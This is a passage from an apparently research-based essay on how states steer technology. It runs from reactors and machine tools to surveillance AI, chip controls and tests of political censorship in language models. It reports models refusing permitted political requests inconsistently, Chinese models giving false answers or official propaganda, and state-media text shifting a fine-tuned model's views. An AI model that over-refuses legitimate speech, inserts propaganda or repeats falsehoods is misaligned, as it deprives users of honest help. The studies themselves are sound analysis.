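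Safety rules can also strengthen lock-in. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* points out that regulators developed their licensing systems while light water reactors were becoming dominant, so anyone proposing another kind of reactor has to satisfy rules written for light water. Other designs also had dangers. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl combined a graphite moderator with water cooling, and its chain reaction could speed up when the water boiled.

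### Was light water a mistake?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that people may be making when they say history locked in a technology. The mildest is that an early choice lasted, which may have done no harm. A stronger claim is that the choice turned out worse than an alternative, although nobody could have known it at the time. The strongest is that people knew of a better option, could have taken it and did not. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the strongest claim describes an avoidable error, and that such errors are very hard to demonstrate. If a better design is available, somebody can profit by paying for its first few plants.

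General Electric and Westinghouse paid for early plants, but those plants used the design that already had the lead. The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour is sceptical of most lock-in stories, but its post *Path dependence* (2011) accepts that a reasonable case can be made for this one. The evidence from the 1950s still does not show an avoidable error, because nobody knew which reactor would produce the cheapest electricity and the sodium rival had just failed at sea. In his notes on the memoirs of the physicist Alvin Weinberg, Touran also plays down the Navy's part. He traces water cooling to a wartime decision by Eugene Wigner, who chose it for plutonium reactors because it looked simple and reliable.

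The orders of the late 1960s look more like an avoidable error. Utilities could have waited for the first large plants to run. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it would have been better to learn before adopting something so hard to reverse.

Historians can't usually observe the alternative to a dominant technology, but Britain built one in its gas-cooled reactors. These also had a military origin, since the first ones made plutonium for bombs. In the 1960s the government chose an improved version, the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor, over American light-water reactors. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) uses government archives to show that state engineers who favoured the project strongly influenced the advice ministers received, while sceptics were scattered across departments. The economist David Henderson estimated that this programme and the supersonic airliner Concorde together lost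 about £33 billion in 2023 prices.

Soft Machines gives some reasons to doubt that this vindicates light water. Torness, one of the last gas-cooled stations, took eight years to build, as long as Britain's only light-water power station, and in 1980 its expected cost was not very different. British engineers had also worried about the safety of light water, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima suggest they had reason to. Britain built far fewer reactors than the United States, which gave its engineers less chance to learn from repetition, so the comparison can't show whether the problem was the design or the small size of the programme.

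### Who programs the machine?

In 1946 and 1947 General Electric developed record-playback, a way to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements, and the machine then repeated them. Its rival, numerical control, began with a mathematical description of the part, which a programmer turned into instructions for the cutting tool. Someone who had never cut metal could write these instructions in an office, without the machinist's skill that record-playback relied on.

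In *Social choice in machine design*, the historian David Noble (1979) used the case of numerical control to argue against technological determinism. The Air Force funded its development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1949 to 1959. The military spent $62 million on development alone, according to lecture notes on the essay, also titled *Social Choice in Machine Design*. The early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, companies would use them only when the Air Force subsidised the cost.

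In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble concluded that the Air Force, rather than cost-conscious manufacturers, had created the market. He also argued that industry rejected equally promising methods because they left skilled workers in control of production. These methods included record-playback and Caruthers's invention, Specialmatic, which a machinist could program at the machine. According to Rough Type's *The politics of programming*, Specialmatic would have saved manufacturers the cost of a team of engineers and consultants, but it never caught on.

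The evidence for Noble's claim about money is stronger than for his claim about motive. His book had a "distinctly polarized reception" among historians, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. Critics say that numerical control won on technical merit, because a recording can only repeat a cut that somebody has already made, and aircraft parts with complicated curves require the tool to move along several axes at once. Orange Pill Wiki's *Record Playback*, an unsigned summary of the debate, also gives the reply that prototypes had dealt with some of these limits, funding stopped for nontechnical reasons, and many factories never needed such shapes.

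Both sides may be right about different customers. An air force that wanted curved wing parts had good reason to pay for numerical control, while a workshop making brackets had much less reason to. The customer whose parts were hardest to make paid for the development, and other manufacturers then chose from what was on sale. Machinists could have lost control of their work in this way even if no one intended it.

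It is also unclear how much record-playback would have protected machinists. Once a machinist had recorded a part, his employer could replay the recording without him. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson judge a technology by whether it makes human expertise more valuable. By that test, record-playback might have raised the pay of the few who made recordings and lowered everyone else's.

Numerical control gave managers and programmers more authority, and large military contractors got the machines first. The advantage of size later faded. In 1983, American plants with more than 100 employees had 60 per cent of all machine tools and the same share of numerically controlled ones. These ownership figures don't show who decided how the machines ran.

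### The Pentagon and machine intelligence

The idea of AI originated in the private sector, but the field grew largely on public money, most of it from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and other parts of the US Department of Defense, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). DARPA's most ambitious attempt to direct the field was Strategic Computing, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about a billion dollars. The programme was meant to advance chips, computers and machine intelligence together, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology. DARPA promised an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

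DARPA made those promises in large part because it needed money from Congress. Robert Kahn, who led DARPA's computing work, thought it foolish to name applications for research whose results nobody could predict. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, also knew the research was uncertain but was willing to name applications, and Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits this with selling the programme to Washington.

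Much of Strategic Computing's software consisted of expert systems, which apply rules written by people. An alternative was the neural network, which adjusts numbers inside a program until its answers fit a set of examples. The initiative had mixed results. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), suggests that many of the initiative's goals may have been premature, whichever approach the agency had backed.

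Today's AI descends from neural networks, and some of the decisive money for them came from outside the American military. According to Defense Media Network, researchers ran algorithms from the 1980s and 1990s on graphics chips that Nvidia released in 2009. Video game buyers had paid for much of the development of such chips. Geoffrey Hinton, whose University of Toronto group made one of the breakthroughs in 2012, had moved to Canada in 1987 partly to avoid depending on American military funding.

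DARPA also supported approaches that later succeeded, so the market does not deserve all the credit for them. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) includes neural networks among the four lines of machine learning research that the agency supported and guided. Another was speech recognition based on probabilities, which led to methods used widely in AI. DARPA has a better record of funding several approaches than of planning particular products.

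Cost may explain the difference from reactors. A few academics with ordinary computers could continue neural network research while it was out of fashion, but nobody could continue developing a reactor design with so few resources. Leading AI models now cost so much to train that an unfashionable approach may be harder to test at full scale than it was in 1990.

### Wages in early industrial Britain

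The machines of the Industrial Revolution spread mainly through private investment, so the dispute about them concerns who gained. As Riso (2026) points out in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, real wages (what pay could buy) lagged behind productivity for several decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 37 per cent between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated, and that wages started to catch up only after that. Other historians find somewhat faster wage growth, partly because they measure the cost of living differently.

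Riso credits labour laws, public education, social insurance and negotiation between employers and workers with spreading the gains. Allen explains the spread without these institutions. He argues that new machinery raised the demand for capital and therefore profits, owners reinvested those profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to grow in line with productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model suggests a third explanation. Early textile machines mostly replaced hand spinners and weavers, while later industries such as the railways created new kinds of work.

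Parliament repealed its ban on trade unions in 1824 and limited the factory hours of women and young people to ten a day in 1847. It made schooling compulsory in England and Wales in 1880 and introduced national insurance in 1911. If wages began to keep pace around the middle of the century, compulsory schooling and national insurance came too late to start the rise, though they may have sustained it or spread it to more people. Unions and factory laws came early enough, but the early unions covered only a small part of the workforce.

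Parliament's 1846 vote to end the Corn Laws, which had taxed imported grain, fits the timing of the rise in real wages, though it had little to do with factories. Cheaper bread raises real wages even if employers don't raise pay. Capital, new industries and reform all arrived within a few decades of one another, so historians can't determine from British dates alone how much each contributed.

### How far the analogies reach

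Historians chose these cases after they knew the outcome. Light-water reactors attract studies of lock-in because they became dominant worldwide and many engineers regret it, while a navy's choice that is still widely liked attracts few. Advocates of ambitious state programmes similarly tend to choose the Moon landing. Kelsey objects that no country today has the industrial and technological power of the post-war United States, and that Concorde is a better warning for a medium-sized country. Measuring how often public selection succeeds would require a list of programmes chosen without regard to their outcomes.

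AI also differs from reactors in ways that should weaken lock-in. A power station runs for decades, whereas companies replace their leading models within months, and a customer can often switch to another supplier's model without rebuilding anything. The comparison fits data centres, specialised chips and safety rules better, because they last longer than any one model. Tests written for today's chatbots could make it harder to license a safer system that works differently, as happened with reactors. Regulators therefore have a reason to write rules about results, such as how often a system causes a given harm, where they can measure them.

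## Statistical studies of government buying and regulation

A statistician can compare thousands of government purchases at once, including forgotten ones, while a historian of one reactor or machine tool studies a single case. The most detailed statistical work on government purchases of AI covers facial recognition in China, where the finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts. Police used this technology against protesters in the earlier invented example.

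### Unrest and police purchases

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, whether the technology works, and how the purchases affect its suppliers. They measured unrest with data from the GDELT Project, which uses software to extract events from news reports, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies.

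They counted events and contracts per quarter in each prefecture, an administrative area that usually consists of a city and the surrounding countryside. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity varies), or roughly 18 events, the number of contracts in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts. The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter. Few prefectures ever see such a large increase in unrest, because the average is only 2.4 events a quarter, so the result probably depends heavily on a small number of prefectures with a lot of unrest.

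The estimate controls for permanent differences between prefectures and for anything that affected the whole country in a given quarter. Adjusting for local income, population and government revenue barely changed it. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, rose most in the quarter after it and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

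Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A factory closure, for example, might bring people onto the streets and also bring the police a bigger budget. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to help predict unrest. Suppose people in two cities are equally angry, but a thunderstorm keeps them at home in one. If police in the dry city then buy more facial recognition, the protest is the likely reason. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way was also followed by more purchases, with an estimated effect of 0.377 standard deviations.

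This method, called an instrumental variable, works only if the weather affects purchases through unrest and in no other way. A storm might also affect purchases by damaging cameras or reducing tax revenue. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies, listed 194 possible violations of this condition and concluded that there is strong initial evidence against every study that uses weather like this. Beraja and colleagues partly answer this concern by reporting that weather alone, without the information about unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases. It probably would have if storms had directly led police to buy equipment. But weather alone did not strongly predict unrest either, so the test relies a good deal on the national political mood.

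The estimate of 0.377 also depends on how the algorithm randomly divides the data. The published result comes from one division, and the median across 100 divisions was 0.241. The median is easier to believe because it is close to the ordinary estimate of 0.20, and an instrumental estimate far above the ordinary one is a common warning sign. Together with the timing, the median makes a good case that unrest led to purchases.

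### Whether the purchases reduced protest

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might show more protest in places with more facial recognition. The study "cannot directly estimate the effect", according to a passage quoted in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. Beraja and colleagues instead tested if weather that usually favours unrest had a smaller effect where police already owned more AI.

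Favourable weather raised unrest less in prefectures where police had more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with average holdings of police AI, and by 0.69, about a quarter less, where holdings were one standard deviation above average. The reduction was more than half where police had also accumulated cameras, though cameras alone had no detectable effect.

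The main estimate is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, although some versions meet a stricter one. Beraja and colleagues also tested whether AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services had the same effect, and found only a small effect that could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, however, the difference between this result and the police result could also be due to chance, so the test is only weak evidence that the two kinds of purchase have different effects.

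Closer supervision of city staff might explain part of the fall in protest. The Population Studies and Training Center (2026) at Brown University described a study of Chinese cities that monitor their grid workers, who watch over households and settle local disputes. These workers carry phones that track their movements, and they must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that introduced this monitoring had significantly fewer protests. Cities that buy facial recognition may well monitor their grid workers too. Some of the contracts in *AI-tocracy* came from the offices for "stability maintenance" and urban management, which might run this monitoring.

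The effect may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, used two pilot projects in China that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people more compliant at first, but the effect faded as they got used to it and reconsidered the risk of disobeying. A conference paper, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026), describes the research on surveillance and protest as inconsistent, partly because it doesn't distinguish visible cameras from identification by algorithm. The contrast in *AI-tocracy* between cameras alone and cameras with AI supports that distinction. Overall, the purchases are evidence that officials believe in the technology, but weaker evidence that it works.

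If digital surveillance does work, most citizens may lose the chance to protest and also be treated worse by their government. Xu (2020) argues that a government without good information about who opposes it has to buy the whole population's loyalty, which is expensive. Digital surveillance lets it identify opponents and repress them individually, so it has less need to treat everyone else well. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument about governments that no longer need soldiers or taxpayers.

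### What the suppliers made next

Police contracts appear to have helped suppliers develop products for other customers. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first contract from a security body in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these firms released about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of these were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before the contract.

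They also compared these firms with others that won contracts from schools, banks or hospitals in prefectures with similar levels of unrest. The police suppliers produced 9.8 more products than the others. After adjustment for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to 4.0, and the margin of error included zero. Beraja and colleagues object that this adjustment removes part of the effect, since contracts help firms partly through the money they bring. The objection is fair if the question is whether police spending helps firms, but it leaves open whether a school paying as much would have helped them equally.

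Oddly, firms in the study that never won a government contract but had their headquarters in places with unrest released about 24 more products in the two years after the unrest, more than twice the gain among firms with police contracts. Beraja and colleagues treat this as a sign that contracts benefit neighbouring firms, but it could also mean that unrest is common in cities where the software industry is growing anyway. That second explanation would weaken the main result, but less so because most suppliers worked for police outside their home city.

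In a companion study, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tried to separate the value of the data from the value of the money by comparing police contracts in prefectures with many cameras per person to those in prefectures with few. Suppliers need footage to train their software, and an algorithm trained to follow a suspect across street cameras can also follow a shopper around a store.

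Three years after a first contract, firms working for police with few cameras had released 5.8 more commercial products. The increase was 1.9 products larger for firms working for police with many cameras, a difference equal to 20.2 per cent of their output before the contract. These firms also released 2.9 more products for government, so the commercial work did not displace the official work. The firms with more data were already older and richer, but the two groups had been growing at similar rates, and adjusting for age, funding and earlier output made little difference. The main weakness is that nobody observed how much footage each firm received. The number of cameras is a reasonable guide, but it may also reflect how keen the local police are on technology.

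These studies measure how much software firms produced, but provide little evidence about what else they might have made. *AI-tocracy* covers only facial-recognition companies, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether police demand drew resources away from other kinds of AI. In an earlier version of the data study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) used a theoretical model to examine that possibility. In the model, a surveillance state's purchases can raise growth while distorting innovation, crowding out other work and infringing civil liberties, but a count of products includes only the growth.

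### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same researchers, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 international deals for the technology from 2008 to 2021. China had the most, with 250, and the United States had 215. Among the hundred largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

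They report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but only relative to their imports of other advanced technology. Mature democracies averaged 18.2 deals each, while autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5. After adjustment for income and distance, the two groups were about equally likely to buy surveillance AI from a given country, but autocracies and weak democracies bought less of the other technology.

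Relative to its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The United States showed no such tendency. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had banned some or all such sales, but these bans did not explain the pattern, which was similar before the first one in 2018. Chinese foreign aid did not explain it either.

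Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a deal, a result of borderline statistical significance. Mature democracies did not show this pattern, and purchases from the United States were not associated with unrest.

Countries that bought Chinese AI systems during unrest later held less fair elections on average, but Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the systems caused the decline. A government that is tightening political control may both buy such systems and hold less fair elections, and it may buy weapons as well. The estimated decline was about as large, though less certain, for countries that bought American systems. Of the 21 heavier buyers of Chinese AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of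 the 23 lighter buyers, but these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

The deals also vary in purpose, from security equipment for a bridge to software that helped Brazilian police seize drug smugglers' assets. Prices are known for only about 5 per cent of the deals. The data therefore show fairly well who bought the systems, but not what the buyers did with them.

### Military money in democracies

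Democratic governments also buy technology to control or defeat people, and civilian industry benefits. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), using data on industries in rich countries and on French firms. Governments often fund industries that are already doing well, which makes it hard to tell what the funding achieves. Defence budgets make this easier because they rise and fall with wars and elections. The researchers predicted each industry's share of a change in the national defence budget from its past share, then looked at what its companies spent.

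In one study, when government funding for research rose by 10 per cent, companies' own research spending rose by roughly 5 per cent, and productivity rose too. Public money therefore added to private research instead of replacing it. This is evidence that government can increase research in an industry it favours, but the study does not show which designs the companies chose or whether a civilian agency would have got better results for the same money.

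How the government asks for technology also matters. In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong studied US Air Force contracts for small companies. The Air Force specified the technology it wanted in conventional competitions, but in the open competitions it introduced in 2018, companies could propose anything they thought it might use. Evaluators scored each proposal, so the researchers could compare companies that narrowly won with similar companies that narrowly lost.

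Winning an open competition made a company more likely to attract venture capital and to sell its technology to the military later. Winning a conventional competition had neither effect, but it made the company more likely to win further awards from the same programme. Some companies had in effect become specialists in winning small research contracts. Open competitions attracted younger companies, which explains part of the difference, but the researchers found that openness also had an effect of its own.

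This fits the history of DARPA, which did better when it funded several approaches than when it planned particular products. It is harder to reconcile with the Chinese results, because police there specified what they wanted and their suppliers still developed commercial software. Access to data may explain the difference, since an American company that builds a part to an Air Force specification gets little it can use elsewhere. Neither set of studies measured whether the resulting products were safe.

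### Data protection in Europe

If access to data encourages AI development, a law that restricts data should discourage some of it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data, and it lets regulators fine companies up to 4 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. The researchers estimated that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit people get from apps by about a third. The estimate comes from an economic model that assumes nobody can predict which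 apps will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. The fall is clear in the data, but most apps were available in Europe, so the researchers had no good comparison group for isolating the law's effect.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) found that the number of venture capital deals for European technology companies also dropped by about a quarter relative to American ones. This comparison can exaggerate the loss. If investors moved ten deals from Europe to the United States, the gap would grow by twenty, although Europe had lost only ten and the total had not changed.

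Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) came closest to measuring a change in design. They used records from a large cloud-computing company and found that, after GDPR, European firms stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less computing than comparable American firms. The firms behaved as if data had become 20 per cent more expensive. GDPR thus moved European companies towards methods that need less data, while Chinese police contracts had moved their suppliers towards methods that need more.

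None of these studies put a value on privacy. Suppose a free torch app makes money by selling its users' locations, and closes because of the law. The app study counts this as a loss to its users, though they might have been glad to see it go if they had known about the sales. To estimate the law's benefit, researchers would need to find out how much people care about such sales and how many were harmed by them. Without that, the studies can show that the law caused losses, but not that it was a mistake.

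### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. If a shortage of chips changes how developers design models, Chinese developers should have found ways to build good models with less compute. The best evidence that they did comes from the technical papers of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

The 2022 rule covered chips that were very fast and also had fast connections to other chips. The American chipmaker Nvidia therefore sold a version with slower connections in China, the H800, until Washington extended the rule to cover it a year later. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication with other chips, a direct response to the slower connections. They also used less precise arithmetic and a design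 in which only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights are active at a time.

It is less clear how much of this efficiency the controls caused. Google researchers had published work on designs that use only part of a model long before 2022, and every developer wants to save money. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 cost about as much as expected from the general fall in costs. He supports the controls, so he had a reason to play down V3's achievement, but the trend he described is real. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments.

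The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to use domestic chips. Huawei reported in April 2025 that it had trained a model with 135 billion weights on 8,192 of its own chips, and in January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released an image model trained entirely on Huawei hardware. These anecdotes prove that models can be trained on domestic chips, but not that doing so is cheap or common. But in another anecdote, reported by the Financial Times in August 2025 from unnamed sources, DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's after repeated failures.

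Measurements of the gap between countries are more systematic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged behind the capabilities of leading American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek gave one reason in a December 2025 paper, writing that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the best closed models because it had been trained with less compute. The controls may have contributed to that shortage, but the average lag doesn't show how much, because nobody knows how large the lag would have been without them.

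Several things make the effect hard to isolate. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, smugglers supplied more, and some developers rented computers abroad or trained on the outputs of American models. The US government also changed the rules repeatedly, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H800. In a better test, researchers would compare Chinese developers that had large stocks of chips before October 2022 with similar ones that did not, to see whether the second group changed its designs more. To judge the effect on safety, they would also need to measure how much compute each group used for testing and alignment, since a developer short of chips might cut those first.

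## Tests of deployed models: do they answer differently under different governments?

Export controls and data protection law affect what developers can use to build a model. Some governments also regulate what a model may say, and researchers can look for the effects of those rules by asking models questions. China has the most detailed rules, so most tests involve Chinese models or questions about China.

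### China's registration test

China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Providers of services open to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch.

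*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes the test. The provider submits 2,000 questions covering political content, discrimination, commercial violations and other risks. At least 90 per cent of the model's responses must be acceptable, and a refusal can count as acceptable. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords.

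These thresholds make refusal an easy way to comply. A company that isn't sure what its model may say about a banned protest can train it to refuse every question on the subject, and the model can still pass by answering the harmless questions in the test. CEIAS thinks companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so they can choose ones far from anything sensitive.

Cui (2025) reported in China Daily that 64 services had registered by December 2023 and 302 by December 2024. The latest count is 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on registered models had signed up with local offices. These totals can't show how strict the test is, because they leave out services that failed or never applied. The regulator also acts after launch. The first phase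 of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

Training alone can't guarantee compliance, because models are unpredictable and users find ways around refusals. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, examined five Chinese chat services in March 2025 and found that they also relied on filters outside the model. Some filters blocked the user's question and others blocked the answer. Sometimes a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer but never appeared on the screen. Researchers who test only the model therefore miss part of the censorship that people in China experience.

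### Refusals by Chinese and American models

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, February 2026) compared nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages it had blocked. They asked almost every model each question 100 times.

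When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, some of them false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models that Pan and Xu scored.

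Regulation is one possible explanation, but Chinese developers also train on different text. If the training text were the whole explanation, the models should have refused mainly when asked in Chinese. They did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but that gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models may also have been weaker, or their developers may have been serving customers with different tastes. In either case, they should also have refused more of the 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about regulations and historical events, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on those questions.

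Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. In the comparison by topic, missing training data could produce a gap on the same questions, because censors have been removing the forbidden subjects from the Chinese internet for decades. Missing data is a less likely cause of refusals, because a model that lacks information often invents an answer instead of refusing. But Pan and Xu counted short answers containing "I don't know" as refusals, so their counts may include some answers where the model lacked information.

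The version of ChatGLM tested came out before the rules took effect, and it refused least often of the Chinese models. Its early release may explain this, but so may its academic origins, and one model isn't enough to tell which mattered. Asking each question 100 times makes each model's refusal rate precise, but the comparison between countries is still based on only four Chinese models and five American ones.

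### Newer models and other countries' politics

Pan and Xu tested seven of their nine models in 2023, and developers have since replaced those seven. In April 2026, CEIAS tested four newer Chinese models: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5. It asked the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects ranging from food to political opposition. Few of the questions concerned China, but when asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi began with Australia and then moved on to China's commitment to peace under the Communist Party.

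On the ten most sensitive topics, Chinese official positions made up a large part of 41 per cent of Kimi's answers in English and 83 per cent of its answers in Mandarin. For DeepSeek, the share of such answers rose from 35 to 75 per cent, and for GLM from 8 to 62 per cent. Qwen's share was about 14 per cent in both languages. The topic affected the answers much more than China's relations with the country asked about. A model that has learned to give an official answer about minorities in Xinjiang may give a similar one about minorities in Estonia.

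The same rules cover all four companies, so the rules alone can't explain why Kimi and Qwen behaved so differently. The companies may have chosen different ways to comply. On Taiwan, however, Qwen was the strictest of the four, giving official positions in place of an answer 97.5 per cent of the time. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it first said that Taiwan was part of China.

This test was less careful than Pan and Xu's because each model answered each question only once per language, and another AI model, Claude, scored the answers. The questions also went through OpenRouter, an intermediary that may send them to versions of a model with different instructions. The results therefore show what OpenRouter's customers may see, and the same models could behave differently elsewhere.

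### Asking for political criticism from Australia

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers at the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from five American companies and one non-American company. In March 2026 they asked the models, in English and from Australia, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or seldom enforce them.

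On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent of requests about the permissive ones, but individual models differed widely.

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
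| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and once said it couldn't make one about any political leader. It then produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Oversight Board cautions that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of the cause.

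Some models cited local law, such as Thailand's ban on insulting the king, but refusals did not match the law very well. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer against Turkey's president, although Turkey enforces its law against insulting him. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, where such criticism is legal, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat anything connected with China as sensitive.

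The Oversight Board argues that models extend repressive laws to people in free countries. The flyer request is weak evidence for this, because it mentioned a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably assume that somebody would hand out the flyer in Bangkok and risk prison, and it probably could not tell that the request came from Brisbane. The limerick request didn't mention a protest, and most models refused it less often.

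Concern for the user also appears in the models' opinions. When asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest, the models were more likely to answer no if the protest was against a restrictive government. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 57 per cent of those cases, compared with 12 per cent for permissive governments. This may be sensible advice for someone in Riyadh, but it also discourages the protests that the government wants to prevent.

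### How a law reaches models it does not bind

Foreign companies that want Chinese customers have to follow Chinese rules. Apple has registered Apple Intelligence for use on tablets and laptops in China, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). But a law can also influence models whose developers don't have to obey it. A European company may build its product on a Chinese model and inherit its refusals as well as its abilities. A developer may also train its model to avoid illegal requests without specifying which country's law applies.

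Governments can also influence models less visibly, through training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues studied how Chinese state media gets into models and how it affects them. They collected newspaper articles that the government had scripted and others that it had selected for an official app, then searched for overlapping text in CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with the official articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

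Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material. Commercial models were apparently trained on it too. When given the first half of a distinctive official phrase, they completed it correctly 3 to 10 per cent of the time.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Llama 2, a small Meta model with little Chinese in its original training data. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model nearly 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese. Other news from state-controlled outlets on the same subjects had a smaller effect, as did ordinary Chinese web pages. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's description of China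 from an autocracy to a democracy.

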